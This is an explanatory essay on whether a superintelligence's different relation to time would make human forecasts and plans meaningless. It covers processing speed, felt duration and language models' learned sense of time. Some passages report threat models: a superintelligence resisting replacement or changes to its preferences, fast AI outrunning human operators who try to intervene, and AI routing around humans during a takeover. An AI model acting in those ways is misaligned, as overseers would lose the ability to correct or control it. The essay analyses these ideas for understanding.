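# Would a superintelligence understand time so differently that human forecasts and plans lose their meaning?

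## The claim and what "understanding of time" can mean

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition follows one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes. Nobody has built a superintelligence. Speculation about what would follow if somebody did goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its best-known name, the singularity, and wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine what came after it met "an opaque wall across the future".

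A more radical claim is that a superintelligence would understand time and causation so differently from us that human forecasts and plans about a world containing it would be meaningless. This is a much stronger claim than saying they would be unreliable.

One example of a forecast is that data centres will use more than half of the world's electricity in 2040. This is unlikely. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, put their consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% in a year. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) put at 28,600 terawatt-hours. If world consumption keeps growing at its 2025 rate of 3% a year, data centre consumption would have to grow by about 29% a year for fifteen years to exceed half of the total. At 17% a year, it would reach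 slightly less than an eighth.

So the forecast is probably wrong, and the meters for 2040 could show this by recording a share of, say, 10% or 30%. The forecast would be meaningless only if no set of meter readings, however complete, could count for or against it.

Something a little like that could happen. Suppose that by 2040 a superintelligence has spread its computing through factories, vehicles and the walls of houses, so that no analyst can tell which electricity goes to a "data centre". It would then be unclear whether the forecast had come true. But the cause would be that one human category no longer applied, not how the superintelligence understands time. A forecaster could avoid this problem by predicting total electricity generation instead.

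### The argument, and who makes it

Set out in steps, the argument about time runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence would understand time differently from us.
2. The difference would put its conduct beyond description in our terms of date, order and cause.
3. Once it exists, events depend mainly on its conduct.
4. So forecasts and plans for that period are meaningless.

No author appears to state all of this in one place. The parts come from writing on the singularity, the philosophy of time, decision theory and research on AI systems, and they do not always fit together well.

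Vinge comes nearest to the conclusion, since he says that the most careful extrapolations end in "the unknowable". But his reason is that the minds in question would be faster and more intelligent than ours, and he does not say that they would understand time differently. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted thinking about the singularity into three schools and named Vinge's the "Event Horizon". Its core claim is that improving on human intelligence will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim adds that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", because one would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, but not that forecasts would lose their meaning.

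Liverpool Biennial's *Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence* comes closer to the opening premises. It suggests that humanity might look to a superintelligence like "a large, sluggish mass that barely moves", then immediately cites the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, who asked how anyone could reason with a machine that thinks "in dimensions you can't conceive of". The first point is about speed and the second is about concepts, and much of the argument's appeal comes from moving between them without noting the difference.

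The premise that events would depend mainly on the superintelligence has the widest support, and it doesn't rely on the philosophy of time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opposed positions, cites Bostrom's view that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences: "Our fate would be sealed." The same survey reports that people who hold this view think it impossible to predict "in precise terms" what would happen next. They do predict the broad outcome, which is the end of human civilisation.

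The three premises do not establish the conclusion on their own. An event can be easy to describe even if it depends on conduct that nobody can describe. A power station's output in 2040 can be stated in megawatt-hours, whatever the reasons of the mind that ordered it. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes a contributor to an earlier debate who made this point with superconducting cables. People who found such cables could guess that they carried electrical work efficiently from one place to another, without knowing what the electricity was ultimately for. The argument therefore also needs the premise that effects are as hard to describe as their causes. That is hard to believe of cables and meter readings, but it may be easier to believe of events that consist largely of somebody's intentions, such as a treaty or a promise.

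### Four things "understanding of time" can mean

The opening premise is ambiguous because people use "understanding of time" to mean at least four things: how fast a mind thinks, how time feels to it, how it conceives of time and causation, and how it uses time in decisions. A mind can differ from ours in any one of these and match ours in the others.

Pace is the simplest of these meanings. A mind's speedup factor is how many times faster than a human it does a given piece of thinking. Multiplying clock time by that factor gives the mind's processing time, which measures how much thinking it gets done. At a speedup of a thousand, one day holds nearly three years of processing time. Vinge separates pace from everything else by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. It would do far more thinking per hour than an ordinary dog's mind, but with the same stock of ideas. He asks whether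 a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight, and clearly expects the answer to be no.

Felt duration is how long an interval seems to whoever lives through it, if it seems any length at all. It varies a good deal even among people who use the same clocks and share the same concepts of time. *Your Perception Of Time Is, In Fact, Warped* (Mariani, 2026) starts with the common complaint that the years go by too fast and attributes the deeper problem to forgetting them. People who complain of this still know that each year had twelve months. Fast perception doesn't establish how long things feel either. Humans usually stop noticing flicker at about 60 hertz, and some birds can follow much faster changes, but *Time May Move Differently Through Animal Minds* reports that some researchers reject the inference that such animals experience the world in slow motion. We can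 learn something about the retina from sensitivity to flicker, but rather little about how a brain combines motion, sound and memory.

A mind's concept of time is what it takes time to be, including whether it thinks of events as earlier and later, treats the present as special, and expects causes to come before effects. Someone who reads philosophy and becomes convinced that past, present and future events are equally real (a view called eternalism) has changed their concept of time. They still think at the same speed, find long waits tedious, and save for retirement.

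A superintelligence could know more about causes than people do and still have the same concept of cause. *Reflections on "Can AI Understand Our Universe?"* (2025) argues that AI can follow causal chains with greater depth and breadth than people can, for instance by sifting millions of variables to connect genetic mutations with diseases. The Network Time Foundation's *When AI Sees Time Differently* describes machines that detect causes and effects too quick for human perception. An article in The Conversation supposes that the apparent randomness of quantum physics hides variables that a superintelligence might discover, allowing it to predict what looks to us like chance. In each case the machine finds more causes in the ordinary sense of the word. A mutation still precedes the disease, and an effect still follows its cause, even if only by a microsecond. If The Conversation's speculation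 were right, the future would be more predictable than people suppose, at least for the machine.

Understanding of time can also mean how an agent takes time into account when it makes choices, including how far ahead it looks. If two people are offered 100 dollars today or 150 dollars in five years, one may take the 100 dollars while the other waits. They may think at the same speed, find the five years equally long and agree about what a year is, but they differ in their discount rate, the rate at which an agent gives less weight to an outcome the later it comes. Assuming the later payment is certain, anyone whose rate is above roughly 8.4% a year takes the 100 dollars.

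The argument requires a difference so large that we could not describe how a superintelligence would act. Differences in pace, felt duration and discounting do not seem to meet that requirement, because people can describe each in ordinary terms, often with a number. A difference in the concept of time seems to support the argument better, but it is also the hardest to make credible. Even if a superintelligence would think a million times faster than we do, it would not follow that it would have a concept of time we could not understand, because pace and concept are different senses of "understanding of time".

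### Dates, and the words "now" and "then"

The dates in the argument's phrase "our terms of date, order and cause" belong to external time, the time shown by ordinary clocks and calendars. *Time* (Becker 2021), a review of research on the subject, begins with this everyday notion of time as a position of the hands on a clock, and the difference between one position and another. Minds that run at very different speeds can share it. A person and a machine with a speedup factor of a million can both be present when a contract expires at noon on 1 March, although the machine may have done far more thinking that morning. Clocks that move very fast relative to one another disagree, but for events on Earth engineers routinely correct for the discrepancy. Anything a superintelligence did that affected the world would draw power, move something or send a signal, and people could date it.

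There are two ways to describe events in external time. Tensed statements use past, present and future, as in "data centres will use most of the world's electricity fourteen years from now." Tenseless statements use only dates and the relations "earlier" and "later", as in "data centres use most of the world's electricity in 2040." Said in December 2026, the two make the same prediction. Repeated word for word in December 2030, the tensed sentence is about 2044, while the tenseless one is still about 2040. Becker's opening mixes the two kinds of description, as most people do. A closed past and an open future are tensed ideas, while the rule that a cause comes before its effect needs only earlier and later. This matters to the argument because a mind might have no use for "now" and "soon" and still order events by date. Forecasts would keep their meaning in that case, since a forecaster can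 rewrite any tensed forecast with a date. A superintelligence's conduct would be beyond forecasting only if we could not describe it even with dates and the order of events.

### Three ways for a forecast to fail

"Lose their meaning" is as loose a phrase as "understanding of time". It could mean that forecasts are often wrong, that the subject is so unpredictable that no forecast does better than an uninformed guess, or that forecasts are literally meaningless, in that nothing would make them true or false.

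There is plenty of evidence that forecasts can be inaccurate. In 2021, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. Their combined estimate was 2037 a year later and 2033 the year after that, according to the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* An estimate that moves sixteen years in two years was not a good one. But the errors ran consistently towards dates that were too late, which is different from ignorance because a forecaster who noticed the pattern could have corrected for it.

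Weather is an example of unpredictability. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so most of the initial measurements become useless after a finite time. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Geneva on 5 December 2036 any better than climate records already allow. But the prediction that it will rain there that day still has a clear meaning, and a rain gauge will show whether it was right.

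The rain gauge suggests a test: a forecast has meaning if some observation would settle it. Philosophers have long disputed whether a statement must be open to observation to have meaning, but the test only requires that being open to observation is enough. No one has to be there to observe the outcome. If there were no people left in 2040, the share of electricity going to data centres would still be above half or below it, or there would be no electricity supply and the forecast would be false. Some forecasts, such as "life will be richer in 2040", fail the test with or without a superintelligence.

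Under this test, evidence for one reading is not evidence for the next. A forecast has to mean something before it can be wrong, so a long record of wrong forecasts shows that those forecasts had meaning. The same is true of unpredictability, because we can only find that forecasters do no better than chance by scoring their forecasts against what happened. Many discussions of the subject collect examples of failed prediction, but these do not support the literal conclusion that forecasts lose their meaning.

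Writers who seem to hold that conclusion usually hold a milder one. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) expects AI systems that build their own successors to bring about a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Yet he puts the chance of such a system at about 60% by the end of 2028 and at 30% for 2027, forecasts that can be checked when those dates arrive. He also suggests that, once such systems exist, AI-run corporations might trade with one another in a growing "machine economy", which could be checked too.

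A plan has a point if the planner's acts change the chances of the outcomes. This is a separate test from whether a forecast has meaning or whether an event is predictable. Astronomers forecast eclipses to the second, but nobody can plan to prevent one. People also sensibly buy insurance against fires they cannot foresee. Elon Musk's advice on pensions shows another way a plan can lose its point. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a podcast audience not to worry about putting money away for retirement in ten or twenty years, because "It won't matter." He based this advice on a forecast that AI and robots will bring a world without scarcity. If forecasts about that world had no meaning, he would have had no reason to tell anyone to stop saving.

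A superintelligence could also make plans pointless by taking control, after which nothing people did would change the outcome. This follows from the premise about dependence alone, without any claim about time, but it applies only to plans carried out once the superintelligence is in charge. Vinge wrote that before then people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and that some ways of bringing the change about are less hostile to us than others. He doubted that anyone could tell which nudge was the right one. That is a doubt about prediction, and planning still has a point as long as some nudges work better than others and people have some evidence about which ones do.

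## A mind that thinks much faster than we do

Most attempts to imagine a superintelligence's relation to time begin with speed. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoners would find a way out over some years of their own time. At that speed, a year of processing time takes 31.6 seconds of outside time, so a prisoner who needed five years to work out a plan would have one in under three minutes. Vinge called a mind of this kind, human in everything except pace, "weak superhumanity". He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that speed would still hold more than 57,000 years of processing time.

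Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes what you would see if your mind ran 10,000 times faster than your friend's and your friend dropped a teacup. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces the passage. The cup would sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", and you would have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. That estimate is a little too long. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is about 75 minutes at that speedup, and a three-hour fall would have to start nearly six metres up. Bostrom is more accurate when he says that a mind sped up a million times could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, since eight hours at that speed come to 913 years.

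The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch makes the same point in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, which recommends showing people a slow-motion video of a crowd, then asking them to imagine AI systems that act ten million times faster than we do. To such systems, people would be "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" objects. Critch finds that this persuades listeners better than any single story of how AI could go wrong. By one reader's calculation from the frame rates, the video probably runs only about 26 times slower than life, whereas slowing life ten million times would stretch one second to 116 days.

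The figure of ten million compares individual components, so it is weak evidence of how fast a whole mind would think. Transistors switch about a billion times a second, and neurons fire about a hundred times. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the same ratio and adds that electronic components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons do. But a brain uses billions of neurons at once, while a chip passes much of its work through the same components in turn. Another of Critch's readers pointed out that the best programs for picking out objects in video struggle to handle 60 frames a second, even on chips that switch a billion times a second. The reader thought a hundredfold speedup "totally plausible" but doubted the rest of the claimed speedup.

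*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit for switches made of ordinary matter at around a million billion transitions a second, because the energy involved in going faster would break chemical bonds. Current computers are about 100,000 times slower, so nobody can rule out a speedup of 10,000 or a million.

### What a second would hold

| Event, in external time | Processing time at 10,000 | Processing time at 1,000,000 |
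|---|---|---|
| A person takes one second to reply | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| Light makes a round trip between opposite sides of the Earth (0.13 seconds) | 22 minutes | 37 hours |
| One hour passes | 1.1 years | 114 years |

The figure in the middle row is for light travelling along the Earth's surface at its full speed in a vacuum. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of that speed, so for a mind running a million times faster than ours, a message to the far side of the world and back would take more than two days of processing time. Light would travel only 300 metres in each second of that time, less than sound travels through air in one of our seconds.

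The mind might not find these waits long, because it could do other work or switch itself off until the reply came.

### Light, sensors and machinery

The speed of light also limits how large a fast mind can be. Suppose that two parts of it, a distance *d* apart, must exchange signals within a time *t* to complete a thought. The signal has to go out and the answer has to come back, a distance of 2*d*, and neither can travel faster than light, whose speed is *c*. So 2*d* can be at most *ct*, and *d* can be at most *ct*/2. Sandberg gives the limit for a signal that goes one way, under which a nanosecond is "about a foot long". (The paper prints this limit as *t*/*c*, which isn't a length, but its examples fit *ct*.)

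If a human thought takes about a tenth of a second to form, the same thought at a speedup of 10,000 takes ten microseconds. In that time, a signal at the speed of light can make a round trip between parts up to 1.5 kilometres apart. At a speedup of a million, the parts have to fit within 15 metres, and at ten million within 1.5 metres. A superintelligence could still run in data centres all over the world, but two centres on opposite sides of the Earth would need at least 0.13 seconds for every exchange, however fast each of them ran. Any thought that required both would therefore form at roughly human pace. The higher the speedup, the more a mind of that size would work like a group of separate minds waiting for one another's messages.

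Sandberg observes that a fast sensor gets a dim, noisy picture of the world. Light arrives at a fixed rate, so the more often a sensor takes a reading, the less light goes into each. A camera pixel that receives a million photons a second collects about 17,000 per frame at 60 frames a second, and chance variation between frames is under 1%. A camera that kept pace with a mind 10,000 times faster than ours would take 600,000 frames a second. Each frame would contain one or two photons per pixel on average, and the picture would be mostly noise. For a mind a million times faster, the pixel would be black in 98 frames out of 100. Averaging many frames would restore the picture, but each new picture would then arrive about as slowly as it does for us, so Bostrom's observer would need very bright light to watch the teacup fall.

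Moving things is harder still. A command has to travel the length *L* of a device, and a response has to come back. At a signal speed *v*, the round trip takes 2*L*/*v* seconds, or 2*Lf*/*v* cycles of a processor that runs at frequency *f*. For a robot arm one metre long, with signals at two thirds of the speed of light and a one-gigahertz processor, the delay is ten cycles. The arm itself adds a far longer delay. If it takes a tenth of a second to start moving, the processor goes through a hundred million cycles in the meantime.

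The mind also couldn't just make the arm move faster. Someone who reaches for a falling cup moves a hand at perhaps one metre a second. For a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours to make a grab that was equally quick by its own standards, it would have to move the robot's hand at ten kilometres a second, not far short of the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth's gravity. As one of Critch's readers noted, the energy needed rises with the square of the speed, so this grab would take a hundred million times the energy of ours. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

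### A different unit of time

We can still describe these strange scenes with ordinary dates and distances, because a constant speedup changes only the unit in which a mind counts time. If an event happens *t* seconds after some starting point in external time, it happens *kt* seconds after that point in the processing time of a mind with speedup factor *k*. Dividing by *k* gives the external time back. Multiplying by a positive number never reverses an order, so an event that comes first on our clocks also comes first for the fast mind. Causes stay the same too, so at either speed the cup fell because your friend's hand opened.

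The factor doesn't have to be constant. A mind might run faster when electricity is cheap and slower when its chips are hot, and then nobody could convert its processing time into external time without a record of its speed. Events would still happen in the same order. If the mind stopped for a night, the whole night would fall at a single moment of its processing time, and it would have to look at a clock when it started again, as people do when they wake.

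The forecast of data centres' share of electricity in 2040 is for about fourteen years from now. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, that is fourteen million years of processing time, but the meter will show the same number to everyone. So if "understanding time differently" means thinking faster, the argument fails at its second step, because we could still date and order whatever a fast mind did.

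Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a reason to doubt that more time to think would, by itself, eventually change how a mind thinks. He reserved the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than clock speed, and wrote that our best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about such minds. His "opaque wall" therefore doesn't depend on speed alone.

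But the dog is an extreme case, because dogs, unlike people, don't write anything down or build on the work of earlier dogs. After one hour, a human-like mind running a million times faster than ours might have ideas that would have taken us another 114 years. In 1912, 114 years ago, nobody had the concept of a data centre, and much of modern physics would have baffled the best physicists. But they could have read an electricity meter, and a 1912 forecast of how much electricity the world would generate in 2026 would have been meaningful, though almost certainly wrong. Even this comparison overstates how far the fast mind would get, because the physicists of the last century had experiments to learn from, and an hour allows for very few.

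A fast mind could also use its time to design a better one. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, including one whose thinking is better in quality. Any barrier to our understanding would then come from the quality of that thinking, and the first mind's speed would only have made the barrier arise sooner.

### People who are too slow to intervene

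"If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change," Sandberg writes. Speed matters when some things get faster and others don't, because a fast process can then finish before a slow one that used to finish first. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, which became possible only once detection, transmission and reaction together took less time than the wave took to arrive. Within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, before any driver could react, a car's airbag control unit determines whether to fire the airbag.

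In both cases people benefit because the machine acts before they can, but that speed works against them when they are trying to control the machine. Sandberg calls the growing difference in speed between computation and those who control it a "cybernetic gap", and also describes an "ethical gap" between fast systems and the human world that has to set their goals. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. At a speedup of 10,000, the system has 69 days of processing time in those ten minutes, and at a million it has 19 years.

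A much smaller speed advantage would matter too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate. He supposes that AI systems run hundreds of times faster than humans, but gives this country only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Even at that rate, a government that took a week to agree on a response would give the country the equivalent of ten weeks.

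A plan that depends on somebody stepping in at the right moment may therefore become useless. Plans that people carry out beforehand are more likely to remain useful. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the American retail chain Target. The company as a whole makes decisions slowly, but if somebody steals chewing gum, an employee can respond at once, because managers spent months or years beforehand deciding where employees should stand and what they should do. Automatic cut-offs work on the same principle, as do rules that make a fast system wait for a slow one.

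### What still takes external time

Critics of Vinge objected in the 1990s that a fast mind would have to wait for much of what it wanted. It would need experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster. It would also need buildings, machines, money, and the cooperation of people and companies, most of which would keep working at their old pace. These critics expected technology and the economy to change faster than before, but without the sudden break that Vinge described.

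Amdahl's law makes the objection more exact. It began as a rule about computers with many processors, and Sandberg explains it by distinguishing steps that can run at the same time from steps that must wait for one another. One processor needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the results in pairs, and so on, so the sum takes ten rounds. Calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another doesn't divide up like this, because each position depends on the one before. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time, however many processors there are.

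The same arithmetic applies to a project that mixes thinking with waiting. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the original time, and a fast mind does that part *k* times faster, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for trials. Thinking 10,000 times faster cuts this to a year and about eight hours. Thinking a million times faster saves most of those eight hours, but the year of trials remains, so the project still goes slightly less than ten times faster.

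This is less reassuring if the slow steps can be shortened or removed. A fast mind might replace some experiments with simulations and do others with smaller, quicker equipment. Faster chips would also shorten any experiment that is itself a computation. Critch's readers disagreed about how much humans would slow an AI down. One thought that people's reaction times would be a bottleneck for any AI that tried to take over the world. Others replied that such an AI could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention, and that AI systems that found ways around humans would outcompete those that didn't. One of them compared a hundredfold speedup to a war in which one side gets only four days a year.

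Both sides seem partly right. Because of physical and human delays, a mind that thought a million times faster would be very unlikely to make the world change a million times faster. But people can fall behind even when change speeds up far less than that. In the drug example, where ten years of work take one, a regulator who needed three years to review each new kind of drug would be too slow.

### How fast AI systems work in 2026

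No system yet has a general speedup anywhere near 10,000-fold, and the speedup varies greatly from task to task. Current chatbots take in a 90,000-word novel in under a minute. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours, so the chatbots are at least 360 times faster. The advantage is much smaller on longer pieces of work. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete.

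METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system spends on them. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert four hours. When AI systems solve tasks, they usually do so much faster than people, according to a note published by METR (2026). But when an agent fails a task, there is no speedup, and somebody may have to spend time correcting the result.

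TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. By October, agents could finish 46% of these two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing software for running models. Testing an experimental tool used to take researchers several days and now takes one, so people and agents together do it perhaps three to five times faster.

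Agents do less well when a task needs many rounds of trial and error. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to shorten the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already cut it from 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% cut had taken the volunteers roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. With up to $10,000 each to spend, the best two models cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%, while two others made no real progress. Developers have since released stronger models.

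AI is further behind in physical work. 24tv.ua's *Отчет Стэнфорда*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 report on AI, reports that robots succeed at household tasks about 12% of the time.

A METR study in November comes closest to giving a figure for how much AI speeds up a whole enterprise. It found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. By Amdahl's law, the pace would double if AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, though smaller speedups across all the work could have the same effect. Judgment may account for some of the work that remains slow. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

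## How time is felt, and what language models know about it

In 1860 the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer asked an audience in St Petersburg to imagine people who lived a thousandth as long as we do but had just as many impressions. An eighty-year life would shrink to 29 days. Somebody born at New Year would die before the first leaf opened, and would know of summer only from the records of earlier generations. Von Baer then shortened life by another factor of a thousand, to about 42 minutes, so most people would never see the sun set.

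The psychologist William James borrowed the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined that we could notice 10,000 events in a second, where we now notice about ten. The sun would seem to stand still, and animals would move so slowly that we would have to infer their motion, as we do with an hour hand. James then considered the reverse, a being that received a thousandth of our impressions in a given time and lived a thousand times as long. Mushrooms would seem to spring from nothing, and the sun would cross the sky like a meteor. James wrote that winters and summers would seem like quarters of an hour, though by his own factor a three-month winter would seem to last about two hours. He thought it rash to deny that some animals experience the world in one of these ways.

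Both men were describing felt duration, which they assumed depends on how many events a creature can tell apart in a second. That assumption may be wrong, but even if it is right, it does little to support the argument that forecasts would lose their meaning. James compared his short-lived people's belief in summer to our belief in the heat of the Carboniferous period. They would believe in summer because of evidence, without having lived through one. The forecast "July will be warmer than January" would mean the same to them as it does to us.

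### What flicker measures

Biologists can measure something close to von Baer's idea by finding the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady to an animal. Kevin Healy and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared published figures for 34 vertebrate species. A European eel stops seeing the flicker at about 14 flashes a second, a leatherback turtle at about 15, and a golden-mantled ground squirrel at about 120, twice the human limit. Animals that were small or had fast metabolisms tended to have higher limits, perhaps because they need to react to quick changes nearby and have the energy that fast vision requires. The highest limit is less than ten times the lowest, far less than von Baer's factor of a thousand.

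Researchers get some of these figures by training an animal to respond to a flickering light. They get others by using electrodes to record the eye's response, which doesn't show what the animal perceives.

The flicker limit may not track felt duration even in people. The limit rises when a light gets brighter, but turning up a lamp doesn't make the evening feel longer. Your ears can also detect gaps of a few thousandths of a second, far shorter than your eyes can follow, yet you don't feel two different durations.

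Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman tested the connection in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (2007). They dropped volunteers backwards from a tower into a net 31 metres below. Afterwards, the volunteers judged that their own fall had lasted about a third longer than the falls they had watched. Each also wore a wrist display that flashed digits slightly too fast to read. If fear had made them see more moments per second, they should have been able to read the digits on the way down, but they couldn't. The fall seemed longer, at least when they looked back on it, even though their vision hadn't become any faster. So if a superintelligence had cameras that took 600,000 frames a second, we still wouldn't know how long a day seemed to it.

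### A mind that works in separate steps

Von Baer's creatures all feel time pass, quickly or slowly. A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, may not feel it at all. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks what we could sensibly say about time for such a system.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate computation for each. The operator can pause the model after any token and resume later without changing what it writes, so it could write half a sentence today and the other half in 2036. The length of the gap between messages makes no difference either, and nor, in principle, would a pause in the middle of computing a token. Shanahan contrasts this with a cook boiling a pan, a child catching a ball and a mouse running from a cat. Nobody can pause their brains partway through, and a pause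 would matter if somebody could, because the pan would keep heating and boil over.

James thought that human experience has some breadth in time, like a "saddle-back" on which we sit and look both ways. When we hear the last note of a tune, we still have the earlier notes in mind. He contrasted this with a consciousness like the spark of a glow-worm, which lights up the point it covers and leaves everything else dark. A language model might seem able to experience only isolated instants of this second kind.

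Shanahan thinks the step-by-step computation doesn't commit us to the glow-worm picture, in which experience is confined to a single instant. Each step takes in the conversation so far, so the recent past affects what the model does next. The computation is meant to predict what comes next, so it is also directed at the near future. If the model has experiences, nothing in its design rules out a saddle-back, a present that includes some of the recent past and near future.

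Shanahan sees a bigger difference in what the model receives. An animal usually sees almost the same thing from one moment to the next, because surfaces are continuous and bodies move along paths. It notices change against that stable background. A model receives a series of tokens, none of which resembles the one before. Shanahan compares human experience to a string of pearls that vary only slightly, and a model's, if it has any, to a necklace of beads in random colours. Such experience might not include change as we know it.

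It is also unclear whose time we would be asking about. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, through copies that don't share memories. A user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue it differently, while keeping the first version. If each conversation has its own before and after, the model as a whole may have no single present moment.

Shanahan suspects there may be nothing to discover here. Following the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that words like "conscious" get their use from the life that embodied creatures share. People might one day apply some of these words to AI systems without ever finding a use for the question of how time feels to them. He calls this a "hole of inscrutability". Many philosophers would disagree. Thomas Nagel, whom Shanahan quotes, argued that there may be facts about experience that human concepts can't express.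 If so, there could be an answer even if we never find it. The two sides disagree about whether facts about experience depend on how anyone could come to talk about it, and an experiment on a language model seems unlikely to settle that.

If Shanahan is right, some forecasts about how long a period will feel would be meaningless. For example, "Ten years in storage will seem long to this model" might be neither true nor false, which would matter to anyone worried about the model's welfare. But "This model will be in storage until 2036" would still be just as easy to check, and forecasts about electricity, drugs or treaties aren't about how time feels to anyone.

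Shanahan's account also applies to a particular kind of system, roughly the chatbots of early 2024. It leaves out images and other non-text input, reasoning before an answer, tool use, and memory between conversations. AI agents in 2026 have most or all of these. An agent that uses tools still computes in steps that can wait, but a pause can affect its task, as it can with the cook's pan. If the agent stops for a week while booking a flight, the seats may sell out, and the next page it reads will be different.

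### Human time, learned from text

Nobody knows how to test whether time feels long to a language model. Researchers can test what it has learned about time from people.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate how similar two years are, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every pairing of the years from 1525 to 2524. That makes a million ratings for each model. The larger models followed a pattern known from human perception as the Weber–Fechner law, under which we notice differences in proportion to what is already there. An extra ten grams is obvious in a letter and imperceptible in a suitcase. Applied to years, the law makes a decade count for less the further it is from the present. If *R* is the present year, the distance between two past years *i* and *j* is

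|log(*R* − *i*) − log(*R* − *j*)|.

If *R* is 2025 and the logarithms are natural, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart, while 1615 and 1625 are 0.025 apart, so the recent decade counts 28 times as much. For most of the models, this rule, extended to future years, fitted the ratings better than rules that treated the years as plain numbers or as strings of digits.

The researchers chose 2025 themselves. But the five models with a fairly clear reference point of their own distinguished most sharply in their ratings between years somewhere from 2010 to 2024, roughly when people wrote much of the text that such models learn from. Using separate programs that measure how similarly words are used, the researchers found that years are unevenly spaced in the text too. This is not very surprising, since people write far more about 2015 than about 1615. Li and colleagues also warn that AI systems might build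 "alien cognitive frameworks" that people can't intuitively understand, but their own results suggest otherwise.

Models have also learned how people say time feels. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) wrote pairs of short stories in which two events last equally long, and asked which one felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing chores or lying on the floor watching the ceiling fan. Psychologists have found that a long period feels longer when it is empty than when it is full, so the evening with the fan should feel longer to Emily. Over a few seconds the effect reverses, so the busy version should feel longer to someone who takes only seconds to read it.

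The full collection has 6,684 pairs and covers five such illusions. Sixty people answered 25 questions each, drawn from 250 hand-edited pairs, and 14 models judged the same pairs. Each illusion was tested from both the character's and the reader's point of view, making ten conditions. People showed the expected illusion in seven of them, and the models favored the same answers in all seven, usually more strongly. On average, the models chose the answer predicted by psychology 17 percentage points more often than people did. When pairs like Emily's were judged from the character's point of view, people chose the empty evening 70% of the time and the models 84%.

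The exaggeration may arise because a model gives the most typical answer while sixty people give a range of answers, or because people who answer quickly make more random choices. One model mentioned psychological research or a named theory in 39% of its written reasoning, but it was no more likely to choose the predicted answer when it did. Both the people and the models were judging descriptions. The models' answers reflect how people describe waiting, and are not evidence that anything feels slow to the models.

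### Estimating their own time

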